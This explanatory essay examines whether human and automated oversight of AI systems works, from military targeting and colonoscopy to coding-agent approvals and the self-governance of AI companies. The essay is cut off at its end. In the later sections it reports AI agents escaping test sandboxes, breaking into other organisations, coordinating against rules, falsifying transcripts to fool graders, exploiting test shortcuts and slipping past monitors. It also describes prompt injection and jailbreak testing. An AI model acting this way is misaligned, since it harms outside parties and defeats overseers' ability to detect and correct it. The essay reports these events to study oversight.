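Military targeting is the hardest case because a mistaken strike is irreversible. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that, according to Israeli intelligence officers, the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

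Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent about 55 seconds on average on each emissions figure. If the officers' account is accurate, the officers had less than half that time to make a decision about a person's life. More time alone would not have been enough, because confirming that someone is male does not show whether he is connected to an armed group. An officer would have needed separate evidence about the person and permission to reject the target.

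Defenders of human oversight can fairly reply that the technology didn't require a 20-second check and that commanders could have demanded a longer one. But then the safeguard depends less on the reviewer than on the commanders, who decide how many targets to process and what evidence is enough. Wilson and colleagues cite work by the philosopher Linda Eggert that identifies problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility in the idea of meaningful human control over lethal systems. The problem of responsibility is clear here, because the officer who approves the strike is the easiest person to blame but may have had the least influence over whether the check could work.

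### Do reviewers lose their skills?

Reviewers also need to know how to do the work they are checking, and they may forget how if an AI does it for them. In an example from the World Economic Forum article, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them may gradually lose the ability to notice that an important clause is missing. If so, better AI systems would weaken oversight, because people would hand over more of the work.

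The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI tools highlight possible growths on a screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some in the three months before their clinics introduced such a tool and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. Sánchez treats this as only an early signal, because the patients or the season could account for some of the change.

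A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of a detection tool. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before using the tool and 27.2 per cent after they stopped, a difference that could be due to chance. This is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, but a smaller loss remains possible. The trial also left out polyps below 5 millimetres, although an earlier trial found that much of a similar tool's benefit came from detecting very small growths.

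So it is uncertain whether using AI for a few months damages an experienced doctor's skills. Neither study covers years of use or doctors who have never worked without AI. Neither tested whether out-of-practice doctors miss more of the AI's errors, which is the question that matters most for oversight.

### When review works

Review works best when the reviewer can check an answer with much less effort than producing one. Sánchez suggests this explains the success of AI in breast screening. A reader can quickly inspect a marked spot on an image, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning as making one. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no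 more common with AI support. The trial showed that AI helped the readers, but it had no group in which AI worked alone, so it couldn't show how many of the AI's errors they caught.

Explanations do not reliably make it easier to check an AI's recommendations. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when its output came with explanations. These findings are compatible because, if the AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to follow it will improve their results even if they get no better at noticing when it is wrong.

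The reviewer also needs to form her own judgment. Green reports that people use algorithms better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation. For the clerk, that could mean looking up the supplier's account number before the agent shows her the payment. This takes time, which an organisation may have introduced AI to save.

Dividing the work can help too. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though the experiments differed in other ways that might explain this. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge whether an answer is right and another correct it. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one flagged fewer errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. But an organisation that mainly wants to avoid missed errors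 should keep rejection easy.

Training and rewards have a weaker record. In one trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI used a chatbot on six written cases. Those whose chatbot gave wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The course therefore did not fully protect them from wrong advice, but the trial cannot show how much it helped because every doctor had taken it. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a 75-pence bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth, which made no meaningful difference. A larger bonus might have, but it would not help reviewers who do not understand the rule they are supposed to apply.

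Choosing the right reviewers may matter more, and an employer may choose badly by giving the job to the keenest user of the new system. In the same experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers. Among the Greek teachers, those who accepted harsh AI grades most readily tended to be younger, more highly educated and more confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

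Researchers know little about whether improvements last. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found polyps in 31.9 per cent of procedures before they used AI, 39.5 per cent while they used it and 36.3 per cent when they worked without it again. After the researchers adjusted for which doctors performed the procedures, the last figure showed no measurable improvement over the first. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot, but cites no trial of the idea in office work.

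Conditions for human review can be better in a real workplace than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics, where a chatbot gathered information before patients saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not, so there was no sign that doctors copied its conclusions. The comparison did not test how doctors would respond to an incorrect report.

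An organisation can find out whether its reviewers catch errors only by measuring it. The share of recommendations they reject is a poor guide, because a low share could mean either that the system is good or that nobody is paying attention. The manufacturing firm could instead add a few fraudulent invoices of its own to the clerk's queue each week, with payment on them blocked. It would learn what share she catches and which kinds she misses. She would also see errors often enough to have a reason to keep looking.

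## Can people oversee AI agents that act faster than anyone can read?

Most experiments on human reviewers give them one answer at a time to check, such as a mammogram rating or a pupil's grade. An AI agent takes a series of actions, each depending on the ones before. A reviewer who sees only the final result may learn of a harmful step after its effects have spread. If she checks each step separately, she may miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. For example, an agent may have good reasons to open the payroll file and to email a supplier, but if it sends the email right after opening the file, it may be giving the firm's salary data to an outsider.

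Even when an agent rarely makes mistakes, the risk of one grows with the length of the task. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of its steps, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a task of *n* steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 5 per cent for 5 steps, 39 per cent for 50 and 99 per cent for 500. Real agents repair some of their own mistakes, so the true figures would be lower, but a reviewer still has more to check with each added step.

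Agents are also working for longer without stopping. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a typical stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

### Why watching agents wears people out

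In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them. Developers build agents to handle tasks nobody specified in advance, so tests before release can't cover everything an agent might do, and someone has to watch it while it runs. That person faces a rapid stream of plans, commands, reasoning and messages between the agent's components. She has to remember what the agent has done, know what it is doing and foresee what will follow. She may be unable to find out some things, such as why the agent changed its plan.

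Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so she falls back on quick judgments, such as approving a plan because it reads well. The agent also does the work that used to keep her skills sharp. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine does more by itself.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may use it in training. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, and these will make users even less careful.

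Some of these steps have better support than others. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility, not as something researchers have observed in a product. Their evidence for the long-term loss of skill comes from users' reports and early studies, including one that measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. The colonoscopy trials gave conflicting results on the same question.

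The experiment in which paid testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands gives more direct evidence that attention falls within a single session. Anthropic had replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Testers stopped it about 17 per cent of the time when it came early, and about 5 per cent of the time when they had already answered 50 or more requests. Each tester met only one such command, so these figures compare different people. Someone who clicks quickly is more likely to reach 50 requests, which could explain part of the gap.

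Optimists reply that people will adapt, just as they learned which search results to trust. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people can read a search result when they are ready, but an agent asks for permission partway through a plan that is already running. Others expect better displays and logs to solve the problem. These would help, but tired reviewers would still need breaks and would still have to meet their managers' productivity targets.

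Mitchell and colleagues therefore direct some of their remedies at employers, who should rotate reviewers and not let anyone who gains from an approval grant it. Software could group related actions into one batch and record whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They admit that such records are a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that slow them down.

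### How often people step in

Claude Code users now approve 97 per cent of requests for single actions. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier approval rate of 93 per cent. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about system commands. In data from early 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

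Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its stretches of work, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when it matters. The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical details or corrections, and in another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Much of this is steering the agent towards a better result rather than looking for danger.

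People are less involved when agents do harder work. Anthropic also studied the agents that other firms build on its models, and found some form of human involvement in 87 per cent of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent in the most complex. Across nearly a million actions, 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later.

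### Checking the work by redoing it

Even an alert reviewer may be unable to check an agent's work without doing it herself. Relins and Birks (2026) make this argument about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. They begin with older, narrow tools, such as one that scores how well two faces match. Testers can measure how often such a tool is wrong. The officer who receives the score doesn't need to repeat the calculation, and she adds information the tool lacks, such as that the suspect was abroad that day.

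A general-purpose model that summarises 300 pages of witness statements does the officer's own job. To check the summary, she has to know what a correct one would contain. Unless she already knows, in which case she didn't need the model, she has to either read the 300 pages, which is the work the police force hoped to save, or trust the model without checking.

Relins and Birks conclude that a policy is incoherent if it promises both the full time savings and meaningful human review. They don't think the model's explanations help, because in experiments a model's stated reasons often differ from what produced its answer. They also don't think forces can easily reserve careful review for high-stakes uses, because a routine incident summary becomes high-stakes when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection.

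Their argument is about time. Delegating a task saves time only if

*s* + *v* < *d*,

where *s* is the time it takes to instruct the agent, *v* is the time it takes to verify the result and *d* is the time a person would need to do the task. In these terms, Relins and Birks claim that for written analysis *v* is about as large as *d*.

Whether that is true depends on the type of error. The officer can check a quotation in seconds by searching for it in the statement. Omissions take far longer to find, because she has to read what the summary left out. She could quickly confirm every sentence of the summary and still miss a witness it never mentions.

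Checking a random sample partly solves this problem. Suppose a police force produces 1,000 summaries a month, and officers redo 100 of them, chosen at random. If 5 of the 100 contain a serious error, the true rate is probably between 2 and 11 per cent. The force then has some basis for trusting the other 900, but about 45 of them probably contain serious errors that nobody has corrected. That might be acceptable for meeting minutes but not for evidence in a prosecution. The officers would also have to agree on what counts as a serious error, and repeat the check whenever the supplier changed the model.

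### Tasks where checking is cheap

In some fields, checking work takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to do it, and the dilemma largely disappears. The clearest case is a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Finding the proof may take weeks, but the kernel can often check it in minutes, and nobody has to read the steps or trust the agent that wrote them. A mathematician still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement is useless. That takes skill, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

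The same approach works wherever people can write down exactly what counts as correct. The manufacturing firm can use software to check that every payment goes to an account on the treasurer's list, however the agent prepared it. That kind of check cannot confirm that the firm owes the money, because the debt depends on events outside the computer, such as whether the steel arrived.

Automatic checks can also mislead people who overestimate what they cover. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which AI models wrote code that passed its automatic tests but was often still unfit for use. These tests try the program only on selected inputs, whereas a proof checker inspects the entire argument.

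Another problem with agents is that checking a result doesn't show how the agent got it. OpenAI uses a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a practice program and retrieve a secret string. Software can instantly compare the string with the right answer. In July 2026, many agents obtained correct strings through a shortcut that bypassed the exercise, and hundreds of agents from the same test attacked another company's systems. Checking only the strings would not have revealed the shortcut or the attacks.

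### AI systems that watch other AI systems

Since people cannot read everything, many engineers propose that AI systems read it for them and refer doubtful cases to a person. Claude Code's auto mode is one version, in which the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user after a filter blocks an action. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of conversations under its own AI review.

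In Anthropic's experiment, the filter and the testers judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so their results can be compared directly. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Filter blocked | Filter allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the filter would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to only 943. If the testers' failures had been unrelated to the filter's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the filter allowed. They stopped 6, so the commands that the filter missed were also harder than usual for people to catch.

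Results from ordinary use point the same way but are less certain. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm. Inside the company, an agent failed to upload an internal report to the company's drive and was about to publish it on a public website instead when the filter stopped it.

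Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that the filter is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the firm Trajectory Labs tried 720 such attacks on each of three Claude models with the filter on, and none succeeded. But with the filter off, only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the company's latest models, so the test could show little about what the filter adds. The attacks had also been tuned to an older Claude model, and a determined attacker would tune them to the current one.

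Monitors help least when they share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions will together miss only 1 per cent if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent if they have the same blind spots. Anthropic found an example while investigating its own models' break-ins of 2026, when it tested new monitors that read an agent's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed the most serious incident because they accepted Claude Mythos 5's repeated claim that it was in a simulation and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

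Other monitors did better on the same material. Those designed to block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, and the auto mode filter would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic tested. These results suggest that combining monitors that work differently would help. But Anthropic already knew what had happened when it ran the tests, so the results may overstate how well the monitors would handle something new.

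Someone must still judge the cases a monitor flags for review, often with little time and without having followed the agents' work. On 27 June 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by agents in a test. The staff investigated and advised that there was no need to stop it. According to OpenAI, the same kind of test led to the break-in at Hugging Face two weeks later.

### Responsibility for the whole process

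Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, consider human review of each output an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want each firm to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process in which it uses the technology, as it would have done before AI.

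In a bank that uses AI to answer complaints, this could mean making one manager responsible for how often the replies are wrong, how staff sample them and when to switch the system off. A clerk who approves 300 letters a day has neither the time nor the authority to do this. This resembles Green's proposal for institutional oversight, although Green would also require an agency to justify a system before using it. However, the manager can act only on problems she learns about, and problems with some of the most capable agents have taken weeks or months to discover.

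### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that they use in their products. Nobody approved the models' actions one by one, so the incidents provide little evidence about how well human approval works. They do test isolation, alerts and logs, which have to work when no person is involved.

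Anthropic's models were taking part in exercises built by an outside partner. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database.

Anthropic discovered the break-ins only by searching about 141,000 old records. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. According to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), two of the three organisations that Claude entered had not noticed the break-ins either. Anthropic's search missed some records, and in August, while collecting files for METR, a nonprofit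 that evaluates AI models, the company found a fourth break-in that had happened seven months earlier, in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Spending one minute on each would take one person about 4,000 working years. A first scan narrowed the records to 9.2 million, which would still take one person about 77 working years, so the company had Claude review them. The review found no other incident as severe, which is reassuring only to the extent that Claude can recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

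People misinterpreted the records too. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were part of a simulation. It later tested this explanation by changing the evidence in the Mythos 5 record and rerunning the model from that point. The model continued its attack when the signs of a real target were clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that the company had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

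Meta announced its incident on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). An outside testing firm, Irregular, had accidentally given the model internet access (Paganini, *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*, 2026), so isolation was again the safeguard that failed.

Irregular also ran the test in which Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May. The public learned of this only in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it and Google confirmed the details (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Gemini reportedly took no information. Even if a company discovers such an incident at once, outsiders cannot respond to or learn from it while the company keeps it private.

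In one case, the internet access was deliberate. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 access for one of its own tests. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, involved many more agents and several missed warnings. OpenAI kept its agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments with restricted internet access. Security software sent alerts to on-call staff. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report.

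| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet, both against the rules | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network | Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI took the service offline, tightened its controls and resumed the tests |
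| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| 16 and 17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 to 21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI responded to an alert, connected the two incidents on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day |

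Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began, and about eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents exchanging messages. OpenAI acknowledges that the staff who handled the June alert had discovered agents using an internal service as a message board. The leaders who dealt with the outage a week later did not recognise how important this was.

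The agents sent messages faster than any one person could read them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. Someone who spent ten seconds on each message or file would need nearly five working weeks to read them all.

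But nobody had to read them all to see something was wrong. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another, so even a single message between them was a warning sign. Some agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. Software could have looked for either sign. OpenAI uses an automatic review in its products but had left it out of these tests. When the company tried the review on the records afterwards, it found that the review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

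Those records were not entirely reliable. Wijk and colleagues examined the transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of them. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents were trying to fool the software that scored the test, not the investigators, but a human reader would still have seen a false account of what the agents did.

Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say they disclosed any other removal that was important to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the timeline of who knew what, and when, comes from the company.

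The day before it disclosed its role in the break-in, OpenAI described another unreleased model that had left its sandbox and posted to the website GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

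## How do AI companies oversee themselves, and why might that be enough?

The break-ins of 2026 happened while companies were testing what their models could do. These tests are the first step in a procedure that each large developer sets out in a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that every major lab now publishes such a framework. People who make the in-house claim believe this procedure can keep AI under control without a regulator, provided companies follow it honestly.

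### From training to release

A developer that wants to know whether a newly trained model could help someone make a biological weapon starts with capability tests. Staff ask the model expert questions and compare how well people with modest training plan laboratory work with and without its help. They often test a version that has not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal reveals little about the model's capabilities and someone may later find a way around it. They also need to give the model good tools and several attempts, because otherwise a dangerous model can look safe.

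Next they compare the results with the framework's thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model counts as High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what 2021 tools offered. It counts as Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

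Someone has to decide what counts as "meaningful help", and test scores rarely settle it. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A company in more of a hurry to release a model might have treated similar scores as a pass.

The safeguards for a model like this include training it to refuse, filters that read questions and answers, and tighter security to prevent anyone from stealing the model and removing the other protections. Testers then attack these safeguards. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, because at that rate all 300 would fail about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker with 500 attempts would then expect five successes, and a single success may be enough. Gadinis reports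 that Britain's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards across many subjects.

An internal review team then reads the evidence and judges whether the tests were hard enough and the safeguards good enough. OpenAI calls its team the Safety Advisory Group. According to Gadinis, Microsoft spreads the work across more groups. A committee of senior executives writes its Responsible AI Standard, and an Office of Responsible AI enforces it through "champions" in the engineering teams. Difficult cases go to a Sensitive Uses review, where reviewers reason from precedent and can escalate a case to the chief executive.

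The decision that follows can be to release a model to only some users. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It widened access in July, after the federal government had signed off.

The company publishes a system card with the model, listing what the model cannot do and where it fails. Gadinis compares the card to the package insert in a box of medicine. It normally comes out on launch day, so it helps users and critics but gives outsiders no chance to object beforehand. A board committee receives reports on the whole process and, at some companies, can hold back a release.

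All of this leads up to the release decision, but a model can do harm much earlier. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so even a flawless release decision would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold applies during development, but a model well below it can still break into another company if the sandbox fails to contain it.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

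The three leading developers share out these powers differently. The table gives the position at the end of 2025.

| | Who decides | Who can overrule them | Who can change the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, together | The policy names nobody, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of major decisions | The board, after consulting the trust |
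| OpenAI | Senior leaders, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The board, which has a Safety and Security Committee | Senior leaders, on the same group's advice |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | The framework names nobody | The company, with no outside approval |

Anthropic's policy requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the company's framework, to agree to a release, so either can block it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose most of the company's directors. This gives it more influence over who governs Anthropic than over any particular model.

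OpenAI's advisers can only make recommendations. The real check on its leaders is the board, which has some backing from state officials. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that the board's Safety and Security Committee could require further safeguards or halt a release. Google DeepMind's framework assigns decisions to committees, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell who would answer for a bad one.

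None of the three companies gives outsiders a vote on releases. The right to change the rules matters at least as much as the right to apply them. If a model fails to meet a threshold's requirements, a company can improve the safeguards, hold the model back or rewrite the requirements. Rewriting them is a little harder at Anthropic, because executives who want a new rule must persuade the board. But directors can be persuaded, and Anthropic published a substantially new version of its policy in February 2026.

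### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document that turns this kind of self-governance into American policy. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has adopted for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories, who do not include anyone from Microsoft or Amazon: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta).

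webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at some length. It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy frontier models should then put four layers of controls and audits in place.

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
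2. An internal team with real authority checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and committed to the steps whether or not that happens.

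The first layer covers what the release procedures miss, since it applies during training and explicitly mentions hacking. Mascellino connects that wording to the break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, and adds that existing guardrails do not always work.

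The accord sets out what companies "should" do. The wire story on webindia123 describes the layers as mandates, but Mascellino is clear that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". If one of the six companies disbanded its internal team, the president could criticize it and its customers could leave, but the accord gives no official the power to fine it or stop a release. If the company kept telling customers that the team existed, an authority might pursue it for deception under ordinary consumer law, but the company could avoid that by admitting it had disbanded the team.

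The accord also leaves out what should happen when a check goes badly. Earlier promises were more specific about this. In July 2023, seven companies made commitments at the White House that were also non-binding and applied only to models more powerful than those already available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. The following year, 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. Britain's technology secretary said they had also committed, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. The 2026 accord describes in more detail who should do the checking, but its four layers set no level of danger at which a company has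 to stop.

### Sacks, Amodei and the homework charge

The signatories and their hosts disagree about what the accord achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, takes this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", but he was still friendly about it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* quotes him as saying at the meeting that "we can win safely" if the companies and the president do this right.

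Earlier that month, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks had suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown and "becoming a panic". The headline reflects a reasonable principle, that whoever builds a dangerous thing and can make it safer should be the one responsible for doing so. Most advocates of regulation would agree, but they would add that a car maker is responsible for its brakes and still has to pass the state's crash tests. The principle therefore supports the accord but gives no reason to stop there. To justify stopping there, Sacks also needs his premise that the danger is small, which the 2026 break-ins make harder to defend.

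Critics usually object that arrangements like this let companies check their own work. That objection is entirely fair for the first two layers, since the people who run the controls and the people who check them have the same employer. Even a very good team of checkers can fail to persuade the company's leaders. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company, months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

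The complaint applies less to the third layer, because an outsider does the audit. But the company chooses the outsider, and the accord does not define a proper audit. A professional auditor objects to this in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly because careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Independent directors on the board committee may well be willing to challenge the chief executive, but they normally owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the public.

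### The case for leaving it to the companies

Defenders of self-governance can argue from what companies know, how fast they can move and what they stand to lose, without assuming that executives are unusually virtuous.

A developer has the training data, the test results, the records of how people use the model and the engineers who built it. It can immediately test a half-trained version, or one without safeguards that it would hesitate to share. An official would have to get this information from the company. Developers can also consult outside specialists when they lack expertise. Before DeepMind released AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, it consulted more than thirty outside experts in fields such as biosecurity and human rights, and according to Gadinis their advice shaped the release.

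This is a strong argument for having companies do most of the testing, but a weaker one for leaving governments out. OpenAI itself writes in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that the federal government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence, expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing. Judging whether a model would help a weapons programme requires knowledge of both the model and the weapons, and no single organisation knows both well. Companies can also be ignorant about their own systems, as OpenAI was during the attack on Hugging Face.

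A better argument is that companies can act quickly. A company can restrict a model the day its staff discover a problem, without a hearing or proof that would satisfy a court. When Anthropic held back its model in April, it acted on its own conclusion about the danger. By comparison, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to the draft.

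The advantage of acting quickly has two limits. First, a developer can withdraw a model only while it runs the model on its own computers. Once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot recall those copies. Second, executives can lift a restriction within a day, just as quickly as they can impose it. In the April case, a government was involved in the decision to widen access, so the episode is not an example of a company acting quickly on its own.

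The remaining reason self-oversight might be enough is that companies can lose money when their products are unsafe. A firm whose payment agent sends money to thieves will look for another supplier, and may sue. Huang made this commercial argument at the White House, saying that "safety is how trust is earned". Investors also watch how companies handle safety. Basu reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This is some evidence that safety affects large financial choices. It also suggests that Altman thinks safety decisions would be harder to make with public shareholders.

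For the worst disasters, the financial incentive is too weak, for a reason familiar to economists who study liability. A company can't lose more than it is worth. If it cares only about money, it will release a model now rather than later whenever

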